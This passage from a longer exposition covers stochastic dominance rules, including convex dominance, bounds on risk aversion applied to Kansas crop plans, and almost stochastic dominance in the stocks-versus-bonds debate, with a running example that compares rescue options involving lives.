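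### Mixtures

All these comparisons take two assets at a time, but investors can divide their money. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One share returns 10 percent in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, another does the reverse, and a bond always returns 4 percent. None of the three dominates another, even by the second-order rule, so a pairwise test eliminates none of them. But splitting the money equally between the two shares returns 5 percent in either year, which is always more than the bond, and every risk-averse investor prefers this mixture to either share alone. A test that allows mixtures therefore eliminates all three assets as sole investments.

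Comparing options in pairs is sometimes enough to rule out mixtures too. Cochran gives a condition, due to McCarl and Knight, under which an option that second-order dominates another also dominates every mixture of the two. This holds if the correlation between them is at least the ratio of the dominant option's standard deviation to the other's. For example, if the dominant option is half as volatile as the other, diversifying into the other doesn't help when their correlation is 0.5 or more.

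In general, however, there are infinitely many mixtures, so nobody can check them one by one. Porter and Bey (1974), in *An Evaluation of the Empirical Significance of Optimal Seeking Algorithms*, noted that dominance rules, unlike the mean-variance rule, lacked a method of searching for efficient combinations. Lizyayev reviews three families of methods that have since addressed this weakness. One starts from preferences. If a portfolio is the best mixture for some risk-averse investor, then moving a little money from it into any single asset can't raise that investor's expected utility. With 60 equally likely months, the only feature of the utility function that matters for this test is how much the investor values an extra dollar in each month. These 60 values are unknown, but they must be positive and can't be larger in months when the portfolio did better. All the conditions are linear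 inequalities, so a computer can quickly determine whether any set of values satisfies them. If none does, some other mixture second-order dominates the portfolio.

The method fails for first-order dominance because that rule covers risk-seeking investors. A small move may make such an investor worse off while a large one would make the same investor better off, so checking small moves isn't enough. The meaning of "efficient" also becomes unclear. Suppose the three-way lottery from the opening section, which pays $0, $1 or $2 with equal probability, has its top prize cut to $1.99. Neither a certain dollar nor the coin flip for $0 or $2 dominates this reduced lottery. But picking the certain dollar with probability one third and the coin flip otherwise recreates the original lottery. Every investor who prefers more to less prefers this mixture to the reduced lottery, and so must prefer at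 least one of the mixture's two components to it. The reduced lottery is therefore undominated among the three options, yet none of these investors would rank it first. Cochran calls the rule that removes such options *convex stochastic dominance*. An agent who has complete preferences and prefers more to less never chooses such an option, but the stochastic dominance theory permits it unless the mixture is also available.

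Allowing mixtures doesn't remove sampling error, and it can make false dominance more likely, because a search through every possible mixture will tend to find one that did well in the recorded months by luck. One remedy is the *bootstrap*, which draws months at random from the record, with replacement, to make many artificial records, and repeats the whole search on each. If a portfolio drops out of the efficient set in half of them, its place in the original set is only weak evidence that it is efficient. Malavasi used a bootstrap to compare second-order and mean-variance efficient portfolios, and also showed that the market portfolio need not be second-order efficient.

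### Which options go on the list

The share of options that a rule eliminates depends on both the rule and the options the analyst lists. If a company sells two versions of the same fund and one charges an extra 1 percent a year, the more expensive one returns less in every state, so it is dominated. Adding a thousand such versions to the list would make any dominance rule look more powerful, although the investor would have the same undominated options.

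Longer lists can also make a sharper rule less useful. Vickson and Altman (1977), in *On the Relative Effectiveness of Stochastic Dominance Rules*, tested a refinement of third-order dominance that considers only investors who mind a given risk less as they grow richer. The refinement removed a smaller percentage of the third-order efficient set from a list of 1,000 portfolios than from a typical list of 100, mainly because of the lower tail of returns. An option can't dominate another that has a higher minimum return, and this obstacle became more common as the list grew.

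Other additions do eliminate options that matter. *Essays on agricultural risk management and agribusiness marketing* simulated returns from several risk management strategies for farmers and allowed them to borrow or lend at a risk-free rate. Suppose strategy A returns 2 or 6 percent with equal probability and strategy B returns 1 or 9 percent, so neither dominates. A farmer who can borrow at 1 percent can double the investment in A and earn 3 or 11 percent after interest, which dominates B. In the simulations, borrowing and lending cut the first-order efficient set by 87 and 69 percent. That narrowed the choice nearly as much as assuming that every farmer is risk-averse, without any assumption about their attitudes to risk.

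Choosing among projects is also difficult because a firm usually can't fund only part of one. With 20 candidate projects and no budget limit, there are more than a million possible combinations. *Incomplete risk preference information in portfolio decision analysis* develops models for finding the second- and third-order efficient combinations of investments, projects or stocks without asking the decision-maker for a precise utility function. Comparing the 20 projects in pairs wouldn't reliably identify these combinations, because a project that looks poor alone may belong to an efficient combination if it pays off when the others fail.

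## Choosing a crop plan: higher-order dominance and limits on risk aversion

A farmer choosing among cropping plans has a shorter list than a fund analyst and often only ten or twenty years of records. First-order dominance may rule out few of the plans. Since the early 1980s, farm economists have narrowed such lists by making assumptions about the farmer's attitude to risk. A stronger assumption admits fewer utility functions, so it is more likely that one plan ranks above another under all of them.

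### Nine ways to farm 640 acres

Mikesell, Williams and Long (1987), in *Conservation Tillage of Grain Sorghum and Soybeans*, compared nine plans for a 640-acre farm in northeastern Kansas. Each plan combined one of three tillage systems with one of three cropping patterns. The farmer could use conventional tillage, plant on ridges left by the previous year's cultivation (ridge-till), or leave the soil undisturbed and control weeds with herbicide (no-till). The crop could be sorghum every year, soybeans every year, or soybeans after sorghum.

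For each year from 1975 to 1984, they multiplied the yields on an experimental field by that year's local prices and subtracted costs at 1985 levels. This gave every plan ten annual net returns, which serve as ten equally likely outcomes. First-order dominance rejected four plans, including all three that grew soybeans every year. It left these five:

| Plan | Average return | Worst year | Best year |
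|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, sorghum | $16,182 | −$6,345 | $48,621 |
| No-till, sorghum | $16,918 | −$21,296 | $58,708 |
| Ridge-till, sorghum | $10,114 | −$11,143 | $39,286 |
| No-till, soybeans after sorghum | $8,709 | −$18,868 | $41,885 |
| Ridge-till, soybeans after sorghum | $6,345 | −$17,197 | $35,289 |

### What all risk-averse farmers agree on

The second-order rule from the stock studies, which requires agreement only among risk-averse agents, amounts to a test on cumulative curves. Let F and G be the cumulative distribution functions of two options. The option with distribution F second-order dominates the other if, for every payoff level x,

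∫ [G(t) − F(t)] dt ≥ 0, integrating from the lowest payoff up to x,

and the integral is positive for some x. The curves may cross, provided that F has built up enough of an advantage at low payoffs to cover any later disadvantage.

The opening section's three-way lottery for $0, $1 or $2 second-order dominates its coin flip for $0 or $2. The coin flip's curve is 1/6 higher than the lottery's between $0 and $1, and 1/6 lower between $1 and $2. The integral of the difference rises to 1/6 and then falls back to zero, so it is never negative.

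When two options have the same number of equally likely outcomes, we can test for second-order dominance simply by sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best and keeping a running total. One option dominates the other if its running total is never lower and is higher at some point. On the Kansas farm, this test leaves only conventional and no-till sorghum. Conventional sorghum must dominate the other three plans, because no-till sorghum's worst year is worse than the worst year of any of them.

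Third-order dominance also assumes that agents would rather face a given risk when outcomes are good, so it can rank some pairs that second-order dominance can't. Suppose one plan pays $2 with probability 3/4 and $6 otherwise, and another pays $4 with probability 3/4 and $0 otherwise. Both pay $3 on average and have the same variance, and second-order dominance doesn't rank them. Third-order dominance favours the first plan, because its less likely payoff is above the average.

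### Why higher orders don't settle the choice

No finite order of dominance will rank the two remaining Kansas plans. This follows from the general conditions in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws* (Mao, Wang and Zhao, 2026). Suppose all payoffs lie between a and b. Write F⁽⁰⁾ for F and F⁽ⁿ⁾(x) for the integral of F⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ from a to x. For F to dominate G at order N, F⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾(x) must be at most G⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾(x) at every x, and F⁽ⁿ⁾(b) must be at most G⁽ⁿ⁾(b) for each n up to N − 2.

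At any order, a dominating option can't have a lower average payoff or a lower worst outcome than the option it dominates. The average can't be lower because F⁽¹⁾(b) is b minus the average payoff, and the conditions from second order upwards always include F⁽¹⁾(b) ≤ G⁽¹⁾(b), which first-order dominance also implies. The worst outcome can't be lower because, just above the lower of the two worst outcomes, only the option that can yield it has a cumulative curve above zero, and that curve stays above zero there however many times it is integrated.

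No-till sorghum averages $736 more than the other plan, but its worst year is $14,951 worse, so neither plan can dominate the other at any order. For the same reason, no finite order ranks a coin flip between $0 and $1 million above a guaranteed $1.

In the rescue case, the worst outcome of either attempt is saving nobody, which has probability 0.5 when trying for the thousand and 0.49 when trying for the ten. For any x below ten lives, the two integrals at order N are 0.5 and 0.49 times the same positive number, so trying for the thousand fails the test however large N is. Trying for the ten fails because its average is lower. Higher orders do help with another of Tarsney's pairs, since saving 1,000 lives for certain second-order dominates a 1 percent chance of saving 1,001. Every risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with a lower average.

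Raising the order of stochastic dominance never excludes an agent with exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−ax) where a is positive, however risk-averse the agent is. The derivatives of this function alternate in sign, so it meets the conditions at every order whatever the size of a. When a is very large, the agent cares about almost nothing except avoiding the worst outcome. An analyst who wants to exclude such an agent has to put an upper limit on a itself.

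### Risk aversion between two bounds

The number a is the agent's *absolute risk aversion*. For any smooth utility function u, absolute risk aversion is r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), the proportional rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as the payoff rises. It is positive for risk-averse agents, zero for risk-neutral ones and negative for risk-seekers. An agent with a constant r of 0.00001 per dollar would pay about $2,000 to avoid a coin flip between winning and losing $20,000. With a constant r of 0.00005, the agent would pay about $8,700.

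In 1977 the economist Jack Meyer introduced *stochastic dominance with respect to a function*, which allows every utility function whose r(x) stays between a lower bound r₁(x) and an upper bound r₂(x). Bounds of minus and plus infinity give first-order dominance, and bounds of zero and infinity give second-order dominance.

To test whether F dominates G, an analyst looks for the admissible utility function that is least favourable to F. If F has the higher expected utility under that function, it also does under every other admissible function. The analyst works down from the highest payoff. At each level, if the payoffs above it favour F on balance, the analyst sets risk aversion at the upper bound, so that those payoffs count as little as possible compared with lower ones. If they favour G, the analyst sets risk aversion at the lower bound.

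On the Kansas farm the results were:

| Absolute risk aversion per dollar | Plans left |
|---|---|
| Any | Five |
| Zero or more | Conventional sorghum, no-till sorghum |
| −0.00005 to 0, in two intervals | No-till sorghum |
| 0 to 0.00001 | Conventional sorghum, no-till sorghum |
| 0.00001 to 0.001, in three intervals | Conventional sorghum |

The switch probably comes at a very low level of risk aversion. If a farmer with risk aversion a values a plan at roughly its average minus a/2 times its variance, the switch comes near a = 0.000006 per dollar, based on the two plans' averages and variances.

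The method therefore picks one plan for almost any farmer whose risk aversion is known even roughly, but the data don't support such a firm answer. In the interval from 0.00001 to 0.00005, conventional sorghum stops dominating no-till if its return falls by $375 a year, which is 59 cents or a quarter of a bushel per acre. Mikesell and colleagues found no significant difference between the plans' average yields. They also estimated that soil erosion would cancel the advantage of conventional sorghum if it cut conventional yields by about 0.6 percent over 30 years, and studies of the wider region suggested losses of 2 to 4 percent over several decades. When they lowered the sorghum yields and fertilizer use to match ordinary farms in the area, no-till soybeans after sorghum was also undominated in this interval, and conventional sorghum remained the only undominated plan just in the more risk-averse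 intervals.

### Where the bounds come from

Mikesell and colleagues wrote that they had "arbitrarily assumed" their intervals, and Cochran found that most such studies either assumed their bounds or borrowed them from other studies. Cochran judged that a range from −0.0002 to 0.0015 would cover most farmers' attitudes to after-tax annual income. That range includes the point where the preference between the two Kansas plans switches, so it leaves them unranked.

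Researchers can avoid assuming bounds on risk aversion by reporting where the ranking changes. Maynard, Harper and Hoffman did this in *Impact of Risk Preferences on Crop Rotation Choice*, which compared five rotations on a 400-acre Pennsylvania farm using 21 years of yields. Growing corn every year ranked first only for risk-seekers, with risk-aversion coefficients up to −0.000011. Two years of corn followed by three of alfalfa ranked first for farmers who were roughly risk-neutral or risk-averse. This rotation had both the highest average and the highest minimum, so its success did not depend on a precise estimate of farmers' risk aversion.

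Another way is to ask the farmer. King and Robison (1981), in *An Interval Approach to Measuring Decision Maker Preferences*, developed a method that infers bounds from a few choices between gambles. They illustrate it in *Implementing Stochastic Dominance with Respect to a Function* with three imaginary income distributions, each with six equally likely outcomes:

| | Six possible incomes |
|---|---|
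| Distribution 1 | $2,100, $2,400, $2,550, $3,100, $3,250, $3,450 |
| Distribution 2 | $1,000, $2,050, $2,650, $3,800, $3,900, $5,200 |
| Distribution 3 | $1,750, $1,950, $2,500, $2,750, $3,950, $4,000 |

Second-order dominance ranks none of the three pairs. Distribution 1 comes close to dominating distribution 3. Its running total, starting from the worst outcome, is higher at each of the first five outcomes, but its total for all six is $16,850, against $16,900 for distribution 3. Distribution 1 would dominate if its best outcome were $50 higher.

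Because risk-averse people disagree about these pairs, a farmer's choices between them put bounds on the farmer's risk aversion. Everyone whose risk aversion is above 0.0005 over this range prefers distribution 1 to distribution 2, and everyone below 0.0001 prefers 2 to 1. A farmer who picks distribution 2 is therefore at or below 0.0005. Everyone below −0.0001 prefers distribution 3 to distribution 1, so if the same farmer then picks 1 over 3, the farmer's risk aversion lies between −0.0001 and 0.0005. Further questions narrow the interval, and repeating them at other income levels gives bounds that vary with income.

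These bounds can rule out most of a long list of strategies. King and Robison generated 500 strategies for a grain farmer with 240 acres who could rent up to 320 more, then applied the bounds measured for two real people. This left eight strategies for one person and nine for the other. The person more averse to losses was left with strategies that involved renting at most 160 acres, while the other was left with strategies that involved renting 160 or 240 acres and risking larger losses. They cite an earlier study by Anderson in which second-order dominance left 20 of 48 randomly generated farm plans.

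A narrower interval also makes mistakes more likely. In an experiment, King and Robison measured how many pairs each method ranked and how often it kept the option the person preferred.

| Method | Pairs ranked | Preferred option kept |
|---|---|---|
| First-order dominance | 0% | 100% |
| Second-order dominance | 7% | 98% |
| Bounds from one question | 9% | 98% |
| Bounds from two questions | 50% | 88% |
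| Bounds from three questions | 83% | 78% |
| Bounds from four questions | 91% | 72% |
| A single estimated utility function | 100% | 65% |

A complete ranking is not much use as advice if, in a third of cases, it rejects the option the person prefers. But people sometimes choose inconsistently, so some of these failures may be due to errors in their choices rather than in the bounds.

### Farmers who sometimes seek risk

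Second-order dominance can rank crop plans wrongly for some farmers, because some farmers like some risks. A farmer who needs $30,000 to keep the farm might reasonably prefer an even chance of $30,000 or nothing to a certain $16,000. King and Robison analysed questionnaires from 17 farmers and found only four whose lower bounds on risk aversion were never negative. Maynard and colleagues cite a study of 72 New York dairy farmers that classed 26 percent as risk-seeking.

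Müller and colleagues (2017) had such targets in mind when they proposed a continuum of rules in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*. Each rule allows utility functions for which γu′(y) ≤ u′(x) whenever x is below y, where γ is a number from 0 to 1. An extra dollar may be worth more at a higher income, but at most 1/γ times as much. The rule is first-order dominance when γ is 0 and second-order dominance when γ is 1. F dominates if, for every payoff level x, the total area between the two curves up to x that counts against F is no more than γ times the area in its favour.

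Mao and colleagues compare a certain $2 with a coin flip for $0 or $3. The area in favour of the $2 is 1 and the area against it is 0.5, so the $2 dominates if γ is at least 0.5. This means that everyone for whom an extra dollar never becomes more than twice as valuable as income rises will take the $2. If both options also come with an independent coin flip for $0 or $1, the ratio of the area against to the area in favour falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and a γ of 1/3 is enough. Background uncertainty therefore makes these rules more decisive too.

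In *Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance*, Huang and colleagues (2020) fill the same gap differently, by setting a negative lower bound on absolute risk aversion. In *Fractional Stochastic Dominance in Rank-dependent Utility and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Mao and Wang (2022) connect this rule to a result of Meyer's. If v is a risk-seeking utility function, everyone at least as risk-averse as v agrees that X is better than Y exactly when v(X) second-order dominates v(Y). An analyst can therefore apply v to every payoff and then use the ordinary second-order test.

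All these fractional orders rank fewer pairs than second-order dominance does. They still require every risk-averse agent to agree, including those who care almost only about the worst outcome, so they can't rank the two Kansas sorghum plans or the options in the rescue case.

### A cap on risk aversion ranks the rescue case

An upper bound can. With exponential utility over the number of lives saved, going for the thousand is better if

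0.5 × (1 − e^(−1000a)) > 0.51 × (1 − e^(−10a)).

Near the point where the preference switches, e^(−1000a) is negligible, so the condition becomes e^(−10a) > 1/51. The agent therefore prefers the thousand if a is below (ln 51)/10, or about 0.39 per life.

The result also holds beyond exponential utility. As before, an agent prefers the ten only if they value the first ten lives more than 50 times as highly as the next 990 combined. If absolute risk aversion never exceeds a, the ratio of those two values can be at most about e^(10a) − 1, which reaches 50 at the same value of a, 0.39. So every utility function whose risk aversion stays below that cap favours the thousand, however risk-seeking it is.

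Analysts can't always count on this agreement between exponential utility and the wider class. Many recent farm studies use a simpler procedure called stochastic efficiency with respect to a function, or SERF. For example, Deliberto and Hilbun use it in *Regional Crop Enterprise and Farm Program Selection on Whole Farm Net Returns* to rank crops and farm programmes in Louisiana. SERF calculates the certain amount that the farmer would find as good as each option, at different levels of risk aversion. Meyer, Richardson and Schumann (2009) pointed out in *Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds* that SERF requires every admissible risk-aversion function to have the same form as the bounds. This extra assumption is why SERF usually leaves fewer options.

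A cap of 0.39 per life allows a great deal of risk aversion. An agent at the cap values each additional life only about two thirds as much as the one before, and the tenth about 3 percent as much as the first. Such an agent would rather save two people for certain than have an even chance of saving a thousand.

### May anyone impose the cap when the goods are lives?

Farm studies don't provide a risk-aversion coefficient that can be used in the rescue case. Absolute risk aversion depends on the unit of payoff, so applying a coefficient per dollar to lives requires a dollar value per life. At $5 million a life, the Kansas study's coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar becomes 500 per life, more than a thousand times too high to rank the options in the rescue case. Risk attitudes also may not carry over between settings. AgriNews (2026) reports that Michigan farmers were risk-averse both in general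 financial lotteries and in choices about a cornfield, but that their attitudes varied much more widely in the cornfield choices.

*Continuum of Risk Analysis Methods to Assess Tillage System Sustainability*, a study of Iowa tillage systems, limits risk aversion in a more principled way. For soybeans, no-till looked better than ridge-till except in roughly the worst 10 percent of outcomes, which was enough to prevent second-order dominance. The study calls extreme risk aversion unrealistic. It takes 4 as an extreme value of relative risk aversion, which measures attitudes to proportional changes in wealth, and divides it by wealth to get a cap on absolute risk aversion.

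When lives are at stake, this calculation depends on what counts as wealth. If only the people saved in this attempt count, wealth is zero when the attempt fails, and absolute risk aversion at that point is infinite. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number saved has a relative risk aversion of only 1, but treats saving nobody as infinitely bad and so chooses the ten. But if agents also count just four people who will survive in any case, even one with a relative risk aversion of 4 chooses the thousand.

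A defender of the cap can argue that lives have equal value. Extra money is worth less to a rich farmer, who has already met more urgent needs, but a tenth person's need to be rescued is just as urgent when nine others are already safe. The cap also does not override the wishes of anyone in danger. A farmer's caution matters because the farmer will bear the loss. Each person awaiting rescue will either live or die, so they want only the highest possible chance of living and have no reason to share the rescuer's aversion to a bad total.

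An opponent can accept that all lives have equal value and still reject the cap. A curved utility function may express an attitude to risk, such as a strong wish to make sure that somebody survives, rather than a belief that later lives are worth less. On this view the cap is an additional moral claim. Calling the alternative "extreme" or "unrealistic" doesn't justify it, because how cautious most people are doesn't determine how cautious an agent should be.

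The opponent is right that the cap needs a moral argument, but that argument only has to show that a rescuer shouldn't prefer two certain survivors to an even chance of a thousand. A wish that somebody survive is a poor reason to go for the ten when doing so raises the chance of that by one percentage point. The appeal to equal value may be too strong, because if it requires utility to be proportional to lives saved, the rescuer can no longer refuse long shots. A cap of 0.01 per life still requires going for the thousand, but it lets an agent save ten people for certain rather than take any gamble with less than about a 9.5 percent chance of success.

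However, the appeal to equal value doesn't support 0.01 in particular, and a fixed cap, like the bounded utility function considered earlier, fails when the numbers get large. To favor a 0.5 chance of saving a million people over a 0.51 chance of saving 10,000, the cap has to be below about 0.00039 per life.

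## Stocks or bonds for the long run: tolerating small violations of dominance

Financial advisers often tell people who won't need their savings for decades to hold mostly stocks, because good years should eventually outweigh bad ones. The finance professor Javier Estrada tested this advice with returns from 19 countries between 1900 and 2009, as IESE Business School reports. Estrada calculated what $100 would have become in stocks and in bonds over every holding period of 10, 20 and 30 years, and found that stocks offered more upside and more protection against bad outcomes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because 110 years contain only three separate 30-year periods and most of Estrada's periods overlap.

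Some academics reject the advice. CFA Institute (1997) summarizes an argument that a longer horizon makes a loss less likely but the possible loss larger, and that the second effect offsets the first. In the model behind this argument, risk-averse investors divide their money between stocks and bonds in the same proportions whatever the horizon.

Ordinary dominance can't support the advisers, because stocks always have some chance of doing worse than bonds. In *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, Leshno and Levy (2002) proposed a weaker relation, *almost stochastic dominance*, which tolerates small violations of the ordinary condition. They argued that most investors would prefer stocks over the long run, as the advisers claim, but that the academics are right that not all would.

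### An obstacle with probability 10⁻⁵⁰

Leshno and Levy invented two assets to illustrate the dispute. Each year stocks return 5 percent with probability 0.1 and 12 percent otherwise, while bonds return 7 percent with probability 0.4 and 9 percent otherwise. Returns are independent across years. After 50 years, a dollar in bonds has grown to at least $29.46, but a dollar in stocks may have grown to only $11.47. Stocks do this badly only if they return 5 percent in all 50 years. The probability of that is 10⁻⁵⁰, but it is enough to prevent stocks from dominating bonds.

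Some investors do prefer the bonds at every horizon. Suppose an investor has *constant relative risk aversion*, meaning that their attitude to gambling a given share of their wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy they are. Their utility is a power of final wealth (or its logarithm), and final wealth is the product of the yearly growth factors. If returns are independent from year to year, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so an investor who prefers bonds for one year also prefers them for fifty. But with these returns, preferring bonds requires a relative risk aversion above about 87, and the Iowa tillage study treated 4 as extreme.

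### The violation ratio

Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the option with the higher average and G that of the other option. Let V be the area between the curves where F is above G, which counts against dominance, and let W be the area where F is below G. The *violation ratio* is

ε = V / (V + W).

ε is zero if F dominates G. Since W − V equals the difference between the two averages, ε is below 1/2 whenever F has the higher average. F *almost dominates* G if ε is no greater than a chosen limit below 1/2.

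Leshno and Levy proved that F almost dominates G at a given limit exactly when F has at least as much expected utility as G for every agent whose highest marginal utility is at most (1/limit − 1) times their lowest. Marginal utility, u′(x), is the value of a little extra payoff at x, and its highest and lowest values are taken over the range of possible payoffs.

The proof starts from a formula for the difference in expected utility:

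E_F[u] − E_G[u] = ∫ u′(x) [G(x) − F(x)] dx.

The agent least favourable to F has the highest permitted marginal utility, M, wherever F is above G, and the lowest, m, everywhere else. For this agent, the expected utility of F minus that of G is mW − MV, which is at least zero exactly when M/m is at most W/V, which equals 1/ε − 1. A limit of 0.05 therefore covers agents who never value an extra unit more than 19 times as much at one payoff as at another. As the limit approaches 1/2, only risk-neutral agents remain, and as it approaches zero, the group expands towards everyone who prefers more to less.

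Suppose an agent can choose between a certain $2 and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.01 and $1 million otherwise. The gamble pays $1 less than the sure option with probability 0.01, so V is 0.01. It pays $999,998 more with probability 0.99, so W is about 990,000. In the rescue case, V is 10 × 0.01 and W is 990 × 0.5.

| Option with the higher average | V | W | ε | Largest permitted M/m |
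|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million with probability 0.99, otherwise $1 | 0.01 | about 990,000 | about 0.00000001 | about 99 million |
| The thousand | 0.1 | 495 | about 0.0002 | 4,950 |

A rescuer can therefore prefer the ten only if they value one additional life more than 4,950 times as much at one number of lives saved as at another. This ratio stays the same when both rescues grow by the same factor, whereas the cap on absolute risk aversion had to shrink as the numbers grew. For example, it is still 4,950 for a 0.5 chance of saving a million people against a 0.51 chance of saving 10,000.

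### What happens as the horizon grows

Leshno and Levy published violation ratios for their two assets at several horizons. These don't match the returns they printed, which give much smaller ratios:

| Years | ε as published | ε from the printed returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.00000006 |
| 50 | 0.0000005 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

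Both columns fall quickly towards zero, so the discrepancy doesn't affect their argument. They suggest that an adviser could set a limit such as 0.005 and work out which mixtures of stocks and bonds remain acceptable at each horizon. The adviser would recommend more stocks for longer horizons.

The example favors stocks because they never lose money in it. Bali, Demirtas and colleagues (2009), in *Bonds versus stocks*, applied almost dominance to American returns and concluded that it unambiguously supports holding more stocks over long horizons. But Moshe Levy (not the Levy who wrote with Leshno) showed in *Almost Stochastic Dominance and stocks for the long run* (2009) that investors with some standard utility functions may prefer stocks for short horizons and bonds for long ones.

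In one of Moshe Levy's examples, a bond always returns 4 percent a year and a stock loses 10 percent or gains 30 percent with equal probability. The violation ratio falls from 0.35 after one year to 0.07 after ten and 0.0016 after fifty. But the range of possible payoffs also widens. A dollar in the stock is worth $0.90 or $1.30 after one year, and between half a cent and about $500,000 after fifty. Marginal utility can vary much more over the wider range, so an agent who meets the theorem's condition at one horizon may fail it at a longer one.

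An investor with logarithmic utility meets the theorem's condition over one year but not over ten. Over one year, this investor's highest marginal utility is 1.44 times the lowest, and the theorem permits a ratio of up to 1.86. Over ten years, the ratio is about 40, and the theorem permits about 13. The logarithmic investor still prefers the stock, but some other investors switch to the bond as the horizon lengthens. An investor with utility −e⁻ˣ, where x is final wealth as a multiple of the sum invested, prefers the stock at horizons of 1, 10, 30 and 40 years but prefers the bond at 50. At 50 years, the stock is worth as much to this investor as a certain 5.8 times the original investment, while the bond pays 7.1 times. A falling violation ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that more investors will prefer the stock.

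*Stocks for the log-run and constant relative risk aversion preferences* (Moshe Levy, 2019) examines investors with constant relative risk aversion. Almost dominance leaves them out because their marginal utility has no upper bound as wealth approaches zero. With realistic returns, they prefer stocks if their relative risk aversion is below 3.9. Many people fall below that level, but a cautious investor could reasonably have a relative risk aversion of 4 or 5.

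*Aging population, retirement, and risk taking* (2016) is more optimistic. It examines the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return, which grows fastest in the long run. It concludes that life-cycle funds, which usually move savers from stocks to bonds as they age, would make virtually all investors better off by switching to this portfolio if the horizon is at least ten years. The qualifier "virtually" matters because, with independent returns, a longer horizon doesn't change the choice of an investor with constant relative risk aversion.

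Bali and colleagues found that the curves for stocks and bonds cross at every horizon. Starting from this finding, *Stocks versus bonds for the long run when a riskless asset is available* shows that once the horizon is about three years, every mixture of bonds and the riskless asset is dominated by some mixture of stocks and the riskless asset. For example, suppose bonds are equally likely to lose 1 percent or gain 5 percent, stocks are equally likely to lose 10 percent or gain 30 percent, and the riskless asset pays 2 percent. Putting a quarter of the money in stocks and the rest in the riskless asset loses 1 percent or gains 9 percent, which dominates the bonds. This is ordinary first-order dominance, so it holds for every investor who prefers more to less. But it supports replacing bonds with a mixture of stocks and the riskless asset, not with stocks alone.

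### Repairing the second-order version

Leshno and Levy also defined almost second-order dominance, for risk-averse agents. They compared four equally likely payoffs of 9, 15, 30 and 1 million with payoffs of 5, 20, 25 and 30. The first option's two worst payoffs total 24 and the second's total 25, so the first doesn't have ordinary second-order dominance over the second, and raising the million to 10 billion wouldn't change that.

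Their definition counted only the parts of the first-order violation where the running total was also worse. They claimed that if this share was small enough and the average was at least as high, all risk-averse agents would agree, provided that −u″, the rate at which their marginal utility falls as the payoff rises, doesn't vary too much.

*Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample. Option A pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise, and option B pays 3 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. The violation is 1/5 by the original measure, so A should be at least as good as B for any risk-averse agent whose −u″ varies by at most a factor of four. But an agent who meets this condition can assign utilities of 10, 19, 26.625 and 32.125 to payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and this agent prefers B, with an expected utility of 22.47, to A,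 with 22.28.

Tzeng and colleagues corrected the definition by integrating both cumulative curves once and measuring the violation between the integrated curves. In the counterexample, this gives a ratio of 3/8 instead of 1/5, so −u″ may vary by a factor of at most 5/3. The theorem is true with this definition and the condition on averages, and Tzeng and colleagues extended it to all higher orders.

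Ordinary first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but the correction makes this *hierarchy property* fail for the almost versions. For example, suppose an agent can choose between a 99 percent chance of $104, otherwise nothing, and a certain $100. The first-order violation ratio is about 0.20, so the gamble almost first-order dominates the certain $100 at a limit of 0.25. The corrected second-order ratio is 0.92, which is above every permitted limit, so the gamble doesn't almost second-order dominate the certain $100.

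This is because the corrected version limits how much −u″ varies but not how much marginal utility varies. An agent whose marginal utility falls at a constant rate, reaching zero at $104, has a constant −u″, so no limit on its variation excludes this agent. The last four dollars are worth so little to the agent that risking the first hundred to gain them is a bad idea.

In 2015, Tsetlin and colleagues proposed a generalized version of almost stochastic dominance that can restrict both marginal utility and the rate at which it falls. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* offers another version, which excludes extremely risk-averse utility functions and can be applied with only the mean and variance of each option.

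Directly limiting how much marginal utility can vary gives a simple test for risk-averse agents. Suppose their highest marginal utility is at most K times their lowest. Let D be F's average payoff minus G's, and let S be the largest value that the integral of F − G reaches when taken up to any payoff level. The agent least favourable to F has a marginal utility of K up to the level where this integral is largest and 1 beyond it. For this agent, F's expected utility minus G's is D − (K − 1)S, so all these agents prefer F, or are indifferent, exactly when S is at most D/(K − 1). For the $104 gamble, S is 1 and D is 2.96, so K can be as high as 3.96. In the rescue case, S is 0.1 and D is 494.9, so the limit on K is again 4,950.

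### Where the limit comes from

Leshno and Levy acknowledge that the limit is subjective and suggest finding it by experiment. A researcher could offer people a pair like the one with the million, but with a much lower top payoff, and raise that payoff until 95 percent of them choose the option that includes it. The violation ratio at that point would be the limit.

In 2010, Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch used the choices of 400 subjects to estimate limits on the violations of dominance that people tolerate. They started from the observation that every subject in an experiment may choose the same option even though neither dominance nor the mean-variance rule can rank the pair. *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost* (Guo, Wong and Zhu, 2013) describes the approach as estimating how large a violation each person in a group tolerates, then checking whether the actual violation is smaller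 than all of these. Changing the size of the payoffs and the structure of the options hardly affected the results.

This is reasonable evidence about what people choose from menus like those in the experiment, but one person may need different limits for different menus. For an investor with logarithmic utility, marginal utility varies by a factor of 10 when final wealth ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and by a factor of 1,000 when it ranges from $1,000 to $1 million. To include this investor, the limit must be no higher than about 0.09 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. Multiplying all wealth levels by ten changes neither limit, so a limit that is stable across stakes could still fail when the range of wealth becomes proportionally wider, as it does over long investment horizons.

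Guo and colleagues also object that if the limit can be anywhere below 1/2, one option can almost dominate another because of a tiny difference in averages. They therefore want users to set a much smaller limit in advance, such as 0.05. They provide a statistical test that, like the one by Linton and colleagues, can reject the hypothesis of dominance but can't establish it.

With a limit of 0.05, the stocks in Leshno and Levy's example narrowly fail to almost dominate bonds over one year, when the ratio is 0.057, but easily do so over two. In the rescue case, the ratio is about 250 times smaller than the limit, so people can disagree widely about the right limit and still agree that the rescuer should try to save the thousand.

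### Calling a preference pathological

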